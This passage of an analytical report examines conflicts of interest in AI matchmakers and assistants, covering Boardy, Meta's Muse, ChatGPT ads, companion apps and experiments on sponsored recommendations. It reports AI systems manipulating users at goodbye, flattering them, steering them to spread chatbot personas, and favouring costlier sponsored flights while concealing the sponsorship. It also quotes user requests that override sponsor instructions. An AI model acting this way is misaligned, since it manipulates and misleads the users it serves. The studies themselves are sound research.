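which simplifies to S > 3d. A success fee of just over $60 would therefore be enough to reverse the ranking that a $20 date fee produces. The matchmaker doesn't need to depend on success for most of its income, only for enough to outweigh the extra dates it could sell.

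### Boardy, its users and its shareholders

Boardy is an AI that introduces founders to investors, customers and potential employees. A new user talks to it by phone for about half an hour. It then searches its network and, according to Boardy's *Warm intros to investors, customers, talent and jobs*, introduces two people only if both agree. The company says its network includes more than 286,000 people and that it has made more than 336,000 introductions.

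Boardy's users have so far paid little or nothing. Solanasis (2026), a consultancy considering whether to use Boardy, found that the terms of service made it free but let the company introduce fees later. Boardy has since launched Boardy Pro, which schedules meetings, joins them and follows up until a deal closes or fails. When asked in August whether Boardy Pro was the business model or whether Boardy would take equity in companies, its founder and chief executive, Andrew D'Souza, called the business model "the trillion dollar question" (Spark of Ages, *The AI With 160,000 Friends That Networks For You*, 2026).

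Boardy is free for users and funded by investors, many of whom are also in its network. Kitsune VC, a newsletter about startups, reports that more than 100 users invested a total of $4 million in Boardy after D'Souza emailed everyone who had tried it. That money was part of an $8 million round led by the Swedish venture capital firm Creandum. The Logic's *Boardy AI raises US$8M seed round for AI networking tool* lists the founder of TaskRabbit and a former chief executive of Bonobos among the other backers. A founder who asks Boardy for an introduction to an investor may therefore meet one of Boardy's shareholders without knowing it.

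D'Souza told Spark of Ages that Boardy maximises "aggregate network goodwill". Before each introduction, it assesses whether both people will benefit and whether the result will reflect well on Boardy. It turns some requests down, and may tell a founder who asks for a large investor that she first needs a co-founder or an accelerator programme. This advice could be very useful to her. But HF0, one of Boardy's earliest investors, runs a programme for startups, so Boardy has a conflict of interest when it advises a founder to join one.

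An operator that depends on goodwill also has reason to favour some users over others. In the formula u + λb, b is the operator's benefit, which here is the effect of an introduction on Boardy's reputation. An investor who takes fifty introductions a year matters far more to that reputation than a founder who asks once. If the two want different things, an AI that protects its network will tend to protect the investor's time. Most human connectors do the same, and investors would stop answering if they didn't, but the founder should still know that the investor's time tends to come first.

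### A fund that backs the founders it meets

In late 2025 Boardy launched a venture fund, Boardy Ventures, with AngelList, which handles administration for startup investing. According to Decile Group, which trains venture fund managers, the plan is to talk to 50,000 to 100,000 founders in a year and invest about $100,000 in each of the most promising companies. Boardy also offered more than 1,000 human scouts 50% of the carry on deals they refer. Carry is the share of a fund's profit that goes to its managers, commonly 20%. At that rate, if a $100,000 investment grew tenfold, the carry would be $180,000 and the scout would receive $90,000.

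The size of the fund is uncertain. African Tech Roundup's *Self-driving VC* gives D'Souza's figure of $170 million in expressions of interest within 24 hours. Decile Group later put the interest at $300 million, and has also called the fund a $200 million fund. Investors can express interest without paying anything, so none of these figures shows how much money the fund can spend.

It is also unclear how much the AI decides. Konrad (2026) points out in *Would You Trust AI To Help Raise Your Round?* that posts promoting the fund come with long disclaimers that D'Souza has the final say on every deal. D'Souza told Konrad that Boardy was "more like" an angel investor who shares what it sees with others.

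The fund gives Boardy a financial reason to prefer some founders to others. At a valuation of $10 million, $100,000 buys 1% of a company. Suppose two founders want to meet the same investor, who has time for only one, and the fund has backed only the first. If an investment would add $500,000 to either company's value, the fund gains $5,000 when the first founder gets the money and nothing when the second does. The amount is small, but Boardy could have the same incentive whenever the two founders compete to meet a customer, engineer or investor. If the fund backed 100 of 50,000 founders, the other 49,900 would be asking for introductions from a part-owner of companies that may compete with theirs.

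The information founders share is a second source of conflict. In half an hour, a founder may tell Boardy how much cash she has left, which investors have turned her down and what she plans to build next. All of this would help a fund decide whether to invest in her, or in her closest rival. Founders tell ordinary venture capitalists such things too, but they know they are talking to an investor, while they may think of Boardy as a service that makes introductions.

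The stake could also improve the service, because an owner has more reason than a free service to keep helping founders after the first meeting. According to Riding Unicorns' *Building the AI Super Connector with Andrew D’Souza*, the fund was meant to let Boardy invest in founders it was already helping. An investment can also be evidence to other investors that a company is good, since Boardy loses money if it backs a bad one. That evidence is weaker when most of the money belongs to the fund's outside investors, and investors who rely on it may overlook good founders whom the fund had no room for.

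Boardy has publicised the fund widely, but the answer on its home page to "How do you know who I should meet?" mentions only what the user is working on, who fits and whether both agree. As with Zillow's referral fees, a user who knows the interest exists still can't tell which suggestions it affects. A line in each introduction would tell users more, for example "Boardy Ventures owns shares in this company" or "this investor owns shares in Boardy". The introduction should also disclose a scout's share of the carry.

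### An AI with its own interests

*Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) argues that AI should become a principal rather than a loyal agent. D'Souza reasons that an agent acts for one person, so the better it does its job, the less anyone else can trust it. A principal acts for itself, with its own money and reputation at stake, and has to keep dealing with the same people, so it does well only if they end up better off. His example is a salesperson who talks a customer out of a purchase, losing the commission but keeping the customer's trust for years. He concedes that no AI is a principal yet.

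He is right that loyalty to one side doesn't protect the other. An agent working only for a founder might exaggerate her sales to every investor in the network, while an intermediary that has to deal with those investors again has a reason not to.

The argument is weaker where people can't judge what they received. The customer in D'Souza's example could see that the bigger contract was unnecessary, but a founder who gets a polite meeting and no investment can't tell whether Boardy made a poor match or her company was unattractive to investors. D'Souza says Boardy knows the outcome of fewer than 10% of its introductions. For the rest, its reputation depends on how people felt soon after they met.

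Having money at stake doesn't help everyone equally. When partners invest in their own fund, they reassure its other investors, who gain and lose with them, but not a founder the fund has turned down, because the fund now profits from her competitors. Software also can't yet pay for its mistakes. D'Souza himself describes a case in which Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, and the tribunal made the airline pay.

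### Whether success fees solve the problem

The table suggests paying matchmakers only for results. Keeper, an American AI matchmaker, has offered contracts with a payment due when the client marries. Such a fee rewards Y over X, and a client who stays single doesn't owe it.

English judges have long distrusted paying matchmakers for a marriage. In *Hermann v. Charlesworth* (1905), a woman had paid a matchmaker £52 and promised him another £250 on the day she married. He introduced her to several men, but she married none of them and sued to get her £52 back. The Court of Appeal ordered him to repay it. It held that the agreement was a marriage-brokage contract, a promise of money for bringing about a marriage, and that such contracts were void. The agreement was void even though he had offered her a choice of men instead of promoting one.

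The judges objected partly on moral grounds, since they thought money should not influence a decision to marry. They also objected because a broker who receives £250 at the wedding gains by pushing the couple to marry, whether or not they suit each other. He may play down a suitor's debts, or tell a hesitant client that she won't do better. An AI matchmaker that advises both people while they are dating would have many more opportunities to do this, and it would know what each of them was worried about.

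The fee also rewards the matchmaker for a wedding whether or not the marriage lasts. Suppose Y offers a 15% chance of a lasting marriage. A third candidate, Z, offers a 20% chance of marriage, but half of those marriages would end within three years. At $5,000 a wedding, Z is worth $1,000 to the matchmaker and Y is worth $750. If the fee were due on the third anniversary, Z would be worth $500 and Y would come first again, but few startups could wait that long for their income.

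A matchmaker paid by results can also raise its income by accepting people who would probably have married anyway and declining those who need the most help, much as A Place for Mom left out families who relied on Medicaid. It also has a reason to keep watching its clients, because a couple who owe $5,000 have a good reason to say that things didn't work out. Even if only one successful client in ten paid, the effective fee would be $500, still well above the $60 needed to make Y more profitable than X.

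In the United States, anyone who introduces investors to a startup for a percentage of the money it raises generally has to register as a broker-dealer. A matchmaker can also profit from a startup's success by owning shares in it, which may be part of the appeal of a fund.

Success fees correct matchmakers' preference for arranging many dates over one good match, but replace it with pressure to finalize a match. They therefore suit introductions where the result is easy to verify and the user can safely say no until the end, which is more true of hiring than of marriage.

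### New York's rules for dating services

New York regulates dating services' contracts rather than their financial incentives. Its General Business Law covers "social referral services", which charge a fee to match people for dating and social contact. A contract may not cost more than $1,000 or run for more than two years, and the buyer has three business days to cancel. If the service costs more than $25, the seller must promise a specified number of introductions each month. A buyer who doesn't receive that number for two months in a row can cancel and claim a refund.

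These rules deal with sellers who take a large payment and then introduce nobody. They do less about bad introductions, and a monthly quota may encourage bad introductions, because an unsuitable stranger counts as much as a suitable one. The law doesn't require the seller to explain why it chose someone or to disclose whether anyone else paid.

The limits are also poorly suited to AI matchmakers. A $20 date token falls below the $25 threshold, so the quota doesn't apply if each token is a separate contract. A $5,000 success fee would exceed the $1,000 cap, although it's the only dating fee in the table that rewards the better match. Boardy's introductions between founders and investors would presumably fall outside the law because they aren't for dating or social contact.

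### Agents that meet before their users do

In Pixel Societies, users' agents talk to each other before the users do. Two agents can find out in seconds that one person wants children and the other doesn't, so the two people don't have to spend an evening together to learn this.

The operator still has to decide which agents talk to each other. A service with 1,000 users has 499,500 possible pairs, and at two cents a conversation, trying them all would cost about $10,000. With 100,000 users, it would cost about $100 million, so the operator has to choose a small fraction of the pairs in advance. It could choose the most promising ones, or give more conversations to users who pay more. The second option is a form of boosted profile, but it is harder to notice because users can't see the queue of conversations.

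The conversations also reveal things each user might prefer to keep private. Suppose a job seeker's agent knows that she is asking for $110,000 but would accept $90,000. If the same operator runs the employer's agent and earns a success fee, it gains by disclosing the lower figure, since a cheaper hire is more likely to go through. Using separate operators would reduce this risk, as would letting each user read what her agent disclosed, although a transcript can't show her the pairings the operator never tried.

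Agents may also represent people badly, as in Liang's model of AI clones. The Fledge.Love survey suggests another problem, which is that many people would rather send an agent than deal with someone else's. Both problems are smaller if the agents only decide whether to propose a meeting and the people then decide whether to have it.

### What users gain, and how anyone knows

The best argument for these services is that they save work. D'Souza describes founders who write to 500 investors and get no replies, which would take more than 40 hours at five minutes a message. An interview can also bring out things people don't put in a profile, such as why their last relationship ended or what kind of investor they found unbearable. Celeste Amadon, who runs Known, compares it to a friend who understands you very well and "knows everybody in your city". Schmincke (2025), writing for Creandum, reports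 that Boardy introduced him to data centre experts while he was assessing an investment, and to other investors interested in AI and finance. His firm owns part of Boardy, so he has a financial interest in its success, but the example is plausible because finding such experts is tedious.

More ambitious versions would search without being asked. With permission, an agent could build a private profile from its user's posts and messages, compare it with a shared register of what other people want and offer, and reveal only enough for both sides to decide whether to talk. It might find five people in a town who would each join a Spanish-speaking climbing group if one existed. This would be difficult to fund, because a company will pay to find a customer or an engineer, but no one can charge a group that doesn't exist yet. Operators that depend on fees will tend to look for introductions that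 lead to a sale, so public or charitable money may have to cover the others.

Evidence about results comes almost entirely from the operators. Amata's spokesperson counts first dates, which is what Amata sells. Decile Group credits Boardy with more than ten multimillion-dollar deals in its first year, and Boardy's home page quotes satisfied users, including one who says he found all of his first paying customers through it. When the host of Spark of Ages credited Boardy with $63 billion in capital raised, D'Souza described the figure as capital "introduced", presumably meaning money that the people involved were seeking or could invest. None of these figures shows how many of the deals or relationships would have happened anyway. Boardy could estimate its effect by holding back a random tenth of its introductions and comparing how many founders in each group raised money.

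Tokyo's government measures a more relevant outcome, marriages, and its own dating app has led to 285 of them, according to SEXTECHGUIDE. That figure can't show whether the app works better than a commercial one without the number of people who used it and how many of them would have married anyway. The city has little reason to keep users subscribed, but it wants more marriages because it wants more births, so it also benefits when a hesitant couple decides to marry.

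## Muse, ChatGPT and companion apps: what the operator gains from the user's attention

A matchmaker has to interview its users, but a general assistant can learn much of the same information from their email and calendars. The assistant's operator may also earn money from what users buy, what they watch and how long they stay. The operator's interest in any one introduction is therefore harder to see than a $20 fee for a first date.

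Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has several such interests. In September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that books travel, sends email, negotiates bills and pays for purchases. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in the first six weeks (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Muse needs access to email, calendars, finances and health apps, which SiliconANGLE notes is far more access than Facebook or Instagram have. It can also organise a user's social calendar (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an essay quoted by SecurityWeek that everyone's agent would work to "improve your relationships, health, career, finances" and much else.

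### Muse's terms at launch

Muse has a free version and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Muse carries no advertising and that Meta may use people's queries unless they opt out. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the company doesn't share users' conversations, or the data stored with their agent, with its advertising systems.

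This is a change for Meta. Conversations with its older chatbot, Meta AI, do influence the ads people see, and Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the chatbot. The privacy policy behind this use of conversations also covers what people tell the chatbot about someone else, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

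Meta enforces some of Muse's protections in software. Each agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other users' agents can't reach. A separate program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. Muse can use a password without reading it.

No such mechanism backs the advertising promise. Meta runs the machines and can still see what is on them, so Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". The absence of ads inside Muse is also a policy, but users would notice if Meta changed it. They would be unlikely to notice if a conversation with Muse influenced an ad on Instagram, because they already expect those ads to be personal.

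Meta plans a confidential version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. This would turn the promise about data into a technical restriction. The model could still steer users toward Meta's partners, because Meta would train it and write its instructions, even though Meta couldn't read the data on the machine.

The first line of those instructions is "Your purpose is to make your user's life better", according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing. An agent that followed only this line would have an operator weight of zero. But the model could still have a preference that it acquired in training or that Meta adds further down in the instructions. Users can open a log of everything Muse has done. If Muse wrote to a climbing gym but left out a volunteer club it had found, the log would show the message to the gym but not the omission of the club.

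### What changed after September

At the launch, a Meta executive told Axios only that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. By 21 October, Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. He said Meta's apps already earned several hundred dollars a year from each American user and that he expected Muse to earn more.

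The average purchase through Muse is a little over $200. If Meta charged 5%, a rate used only for illustration, it would earn about $10 on each purchase, and a user would have to make about 30 purchases a year to bring in $300. Needing that many purchases would give Meta a strong reason to favor suggestions that end in a payment.

Zuckerberg also said that users could connect Muse to Meta's other apps to improve the content and ads they see there. The source is an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), which doesn't specify what data would be shared. An optional connection doesn't necessarily break the September promise, but if most users choose it, the separation from advertising will protect only the minority who declined. According to the same translation, the confidential version was still to come.

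Hutchinson's *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (2026), citing reporting by Wired, says security researchers found that the Muse app had extracted information about users' personal contacts. This information would be useful for an agent that introduces people, since friends of friends are often good candidates. But a user's permission does not amount to consent from contacts who never signed up.

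Meta expanded Muse to the United Kingdom in November, as Hutchinson's *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (2026) reports, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch in December.

### Whether Muse suggests new people

Meta's launch announcement describes no feature that suggests new people, groups or events. Its social examples concern people the user already knows. For instance, Muse can plan a dinner party menu and remember the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. The conflict over introductions is therefore a future possibility, but it could arise without much new engineering. Muse already sends unprompted messages, and its "Ideas" tab, which bases suggestions on the user's goals and habits, could easily suggest a climbing group.

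The way Muse finds products suggests how a bias might enter. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code, found that Muse either browses the web, which is slow and unreliable, or takes products from the catalogue of Shopify, a company that runs online shops. He described the catalogue as exact. Muse could search for climbing groups in the same two ways. Facebook's groups, which Facebook has long recommended to its users, are already in a database Meta owns, while a volunteer club may exist only on an old website, where Muse could miss it.

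A missing candidate would not prove steering, however. Amazon has refused Muse access to its website, so Muse may leave out a good offer there because of a rival's decision. A club or social network could also refuse it access.

Meta's fees and advertising revenue could both affect how much it gains from an introduction. Suppose it earns $300 a year in advertising revenue from a woman who spends an hour a day on its apps, or about 82 cents an hour. She asks Muse for a climbing group, and climbing will take up 150 hours a year. If she would have spent a third of those hours on Meta's apps, joining any group would cost Meta about $41 in lost advertising revenue. A commercial gym with a $900 annual membership would pay Meta $45 at a 5% fee, while a volunteer club would pay nothing. Meta's net gain, b in the formula u + λb, would then be about +$4 for the gym and −$41 for the club.

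The sign of b is uncertain. Climbers arrange lifts on WhatsApp and post photos on Instagram, so a user with new friends might well spend more time on Meta's apps. Meta could find out by comparing users, but outsiders can't tell from its business model alone whether it gains when people go out.

Meta is also working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how personal agents communicate with businesses' agents, and Zuckerberg has described a network of billions of cooperating Muse agents. If those agents also introduced users to each other, Meta would run the agents on both sides and would face the problem of dual agency on a far larger scale than any matchmaker does.

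### Advertising in ChatGPT and a pledge to have none

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription. Its rules, published the month before in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, require it to label ads and keep them separate from answers. They also bar advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's recommendations or seeing conversations, and exclude ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI also wrote that it doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

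Meta promises to keep Muse conversations out of its own advertising systems. OpenAI uses the subject of a conversation to choose an ad but doesn't share the conversation with the advertiser. If someone tells ChatGPT that she has just moved and knows nobody, OpenAI's rules would let a social club advertise below the answer but not pay for a place in it.

That is a useful protection, and a label lets the user discount what she sees. But she can't check that the answer is independent, and the rule covers only advertising. An operator could follow the rule and still favour a business it had invested in, or one that paid it commission on sales.

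The rules are harder to apply to an agent that acts. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the company extended them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, and that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. An agent with these abilities could also arrange an introduction on request. A labelled ad can go below a chatbot's answer, but an email to a climbing club has no place for one, so a sponsor would have to influence which club the agent wrote to. OpenAI's January rules, which predate Dots, promise independent answers, and an agent's actions need the same promise.

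Anthropic has gone further and pledged to carry no ads at all. In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), it wrote that its assistant, Claude, would show no sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It added that it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. The pledge removes one source of conflict, payment by the person or group being introduced. Anthropic still earns money from subscriptions, so it gains if users stay, and its pledge is a policy just as Meta's is. (Whether a model would obey an instruction to favour a sponsor is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.)

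### When the operator gains if nobody else is there

An operator can also gain when a user talks to its AI instead of meeting people, depending on how the operator makes money. Each extra conversation gives it another chance to show an ad, but if it charges a flat subscription instead, the extra conversation only adds to its costs. Suppose each message costs the operator two cents to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages leaves it $14, and one who sends 600 leaves it $8. The most profitable subscribers pay every month and say little, so the operator has reason to make its AI hard to give up, but not to prolong every chat.

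Muse is expensive to run, which gives Meta a reason to avoid idle conversation with free users for now. That may not last, since Meta expects to use its computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year and has already announced an avatar that people can have long conversations with.

Companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend or partner, have the clearest conflict. They sell companionship, and a user who finds it elsewhere may cancel. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how six popular apps replied to 1,200 farewells: Replika, Chai, Character.AI, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly with each companion before saying goodbye.

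About 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition (43% in an earlier version of the paper). Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo they were about to share, and others implied that they would suffer alone. In a few replies, the character described physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from more than half at PolyBuzz to zero at Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing.

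The researchers then ran four experiments with 3,300 American adults, comparing manipulative replies to a goodbye with neutral ones. The most effective manipulative replies led to up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as neutral replies did. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

A fourteenfold increase can still be small in absolute terms. If a neutral reply led to 0.2 further messages on average, the most effective manipulation would lead to 2.8. The experiments also measured only a single conversation, so they can't show whether anyone saw less of their friends. Participants in the last experiment said the manipulative replies made them more likely to quit the app and to speak badly of it, which suggests that the tactic could hurt an operator more than it helps.

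The study also does not establish that the companies designed these replies. A character written as a jealous lover may protest when the user says goodbye because jealous lovers do that in fiction, and some users choose such characters on purpose. But an operator that measures how long people stay would see the effect in its data and could remove it.

### Whether assistants displace human contact

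Longer studies better address whether people meet each other less. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal conversation, impersonal conversation or conversation on any topic. Those who used the chatbot most each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people.

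The researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, so people may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were already lonely. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. A company could settle the question of cause by limiting conversation time for a random group of users, then asking both them and other users some months later how often they saw friends.

An assistant can also affect relationships through its advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI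 more and were more inclined to use it again.

This is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the flattery at random. The study measured what people intended to do, and some of them may have called their friend anyway. Still, it describes a conflict of interest that can arise even if the operator doesn't intend to isolate anyone. If an operator trains its model on users' approval, the model will agree with them, and will sometimes talk a user out of an apology that would have saved a friendship. Suggesting that a lonely person contact an old friend may be better than introducing them to any stranger, but the operator earns nothing from it.

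An assistant can also make it easier for people to meet, for example by drafting a difficult message or finding an evening when both are free. Because the same product can bring people together and keep them apart, total hours of use are a poor measure of the harm. It would be more informative to know what an assistant does when a user says she is lonely, and how often its reply leads her to contact another person.

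### Chatbots that urged users to build communities

During 2025 some chatbots sent their users to communities centred on the chatbots themselves. Adele Lopez (2025) described many cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Users, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-4o, posted that their chatbot had taken a name and declared itself awake. These personas often wrote about spirals and recursion. Some encouraged their users to start forums, chat groups or websites, or to publish prompts that would produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Users who did so met others with personas like their own.

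If the model did this to spread the persona, it would be steering users in its own interest, without any decision by its operator. The posts don't establish that motive. Chatbots tend to continue in whatever direction a user seems to enjoy, and a person thrilled by an awakened AI will probably also welcome a plan to tell the world. The models had also learned from a lot of fiction in which machines wake up and seek others of their kind. Once the first prompts were online, people copied them, so similar personas could appear in many places without any coordination between models.

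Lopez's cases also came from what people chose to post in public, so they leave out people whose chatbot never proposed a forum and people who ignored the proposal. Estimating how common the behaviour was would require the total number of conversations, which is missing.

The training of GPT-4o offers a more ordinary explanation for at least part of it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model too flattering, and later traced part of the problem to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model rewarded for pleasing people can support a grand project even if it has no goal of its own.

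Researchers could test the competing explanations by starting many fresh conversations, varying how much interest the user shows in AI consciousness, and counting how often the model suggests a community unasked. They could then have the model choose between two groups that suit the user equally well, only one of which would spread the persona. If the model consistently chose that group, even for users who had shown no interest in AI consciousness, this would be much better evidence of an aim to spread the persona than enthusiastic posts are.

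## Experiments on sponsored recommendations by language models

An operator's promise to keep sponsors from influencing its assistant's answers matters only if sponsors could otherwise do so. Researchers have tested whether they can by telling language models about a sponsor and recording what the models recommend. Most of these experiments concern flights and books, so the results apply only partly to introductions.

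### How a sponsor can influence an answer

The simplest way to make a model give sponsored recommendations is to add a line to the system prompt telling it to favour certain sellers. Users are unlikely to notice the change from the quality of the model's other answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructions to serve ads lowered models' scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

An operator can also train a model to advertise. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes showing the model examples of well-placed ads, then rewarding it according to whether users accept, ignore or reject its ads. When a user asks a question, the model fetches ordinary information and a sponsor's material separately, then writes one answer from both, with any required disclaimer. A model rewarded for accepted ads may also learn to persuade people, and reading its instructions would not reveal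 this.

Selling ad space beside an answer could influence the answer's text, though in principle the two are separate. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google chooses the ads for its AI-generated search summaries partly from their text. If answers about gyms attracted better-paying ads than answers about volunteer clubs, an operator would have a reason to mention gyms even if no gym had paid for it.

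An operator could auction places to sponsors. Search engines let advertisers bid on keywords, but *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) points out that a user's aims can shift during a conversation. It adds that letting advertisers bid on individual queries could expose private messages to them. In the formula u + λb, an auction would make the operator's benefit b change with every request. A gym would presumably bid more for a newcomer who had just told her agent she knew nobody in the city.

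### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on conflicts between the interests of a user and a sponsor. They identified seven situations where these conflicts arise. A model might recommend a more expensive product because it is sponsored, interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored product, praise a sponsored product unfairly, or fail to mention the sponsorship or a flaw in the product. It might also send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself, or recommend a service likely to harm the user.

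In the main test, the model worked for a flight-booking site. Its system prompt named some sponsoring airlines and encouraged, but didn't require, the model to favour them. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in every trial, so a preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

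In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if it did, whether it left out the price or the sponsorship. The table gives both sets of results for five of the newer models, averaged over users' backgrounds and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the price | Left out the sponsorship |
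|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

The models that favoured sponsors least were not the most open about sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often of these five, but it almost never disclosed that an alternative was sponsored. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed sponsorship more often, but it mentioned the sponsored flight every time and nearly always described it more favourably than the one the user had asked for. Because sponsors were chosen at random, an impartial assistant would describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so a user who checked those details would have found no errors.

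The user's apparent wealth also affected the advice. Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time when details in the request suggested a privileged user and 49% of the time when they suggested a disadvantaged one. When models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by about 17 percentage points for privileged users and fell by about 9 for disadvantaged users, though the decrease could be due to chance.

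To separate the user's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for wealth and commission and fitted a formula close to u + λb:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ r c_s

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The weights β and γ measure how strongly the model responds to the user's interest and the company's, so γ/β corresponds to λ. The term α is the model's tendency to pick the sponsor regardless of price, wealth or commission. Dividing by wealth reflects the assumption that the same amount of money matters less to a richer user. An extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but 0.35% for someone with $200,000.

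Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission, and many had a high α. Some recommended flights the user couldn't afford. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still suggested the more expensive one 21% of the time on average. When they could afford neither, the figure was 32%.

Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest at least partly prevented this behavior in most models. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight under that instruction and almost every similar one, and often did so more than 90% of the time. The study doesn't explain why. Such an instruction is therefore poor evidence that a model will act in the customer's interest, unless someone has tested that model with it.

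The test most similar to an introduction involved payday lenders, which offer short-term, expensive loans. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote such lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of replies, while the nine other models tested did so in at least 60%. An agent under similar instructions might send a distressed user to an unsuitable therapist or debt adviser who had paid for referrals.

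View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog post, objects that the models were only following instructions and that a wealthy traveller may reasonably prefer a better airline to a cheaper one. The study can't show whether any real chatbot favours sponsors. But the instruction left the choice to the model, and the models chose very differently, so an operator's choice of model affects how much sponsorship influences recommendations. The objection about airlines is weaker because sponsorship was assigned at random, so the more expensive flight was not on a better airline on average.

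### A short request from the user

In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added a request of at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
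|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request combined the table credited in the title with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. In the open models, that instruction alone produced most of the benefit. The researchers didn't test the table without it, so a user who asked only for a table might get much less protection.

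Maier and colleagues also compared the user's request for a table with an operator's instruction to serve only the customer. The instruction cut GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the request cut them to zero. The operator's easiest remedy is to delete the line about sponsors. Maier and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that a user can do more than the operator.

A more basic limit is that the remedy only helps people who know about it. Someone who doesn't suspect a sponsor has no reason to ask for a neutral table. Maier and colleagues suggest teaching the habit in schools and expect price-comparison sites to help everyone else. Neither would help much when an agent acts without being asked, because the user never writes a request to which she could add the extra sentence.

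Asking for a table would also work less well for introductions. The model was given both flights, but a table of climbing groups can't include a club the agent never searched for. Introductions have no obvious equivalent of "cheapest". A user can ask her agent to sort groups by distance or membership fee, but not by whether she will make friends there. Asking for a table could still be useful if it made the agent show several groups instead of one.

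The replication supports most of the original findings. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model seems to have treated sponsorship as a fixed bonus, regardless of how much the sponsor paid. Under this kind of instruction, a small payment from a gym might influence recommendations as much as a large one. An operator could make the bonus proportional to the payment by including the amount in its ranking code.

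The exact percentages are less reliable than these large differences. Both teams used another language model as a judge to classify replies. When Maier and colleagues compared three judges on the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The classifications differed even more on whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship, so the last column of the first table, which relies on a single judge, is the least certain.

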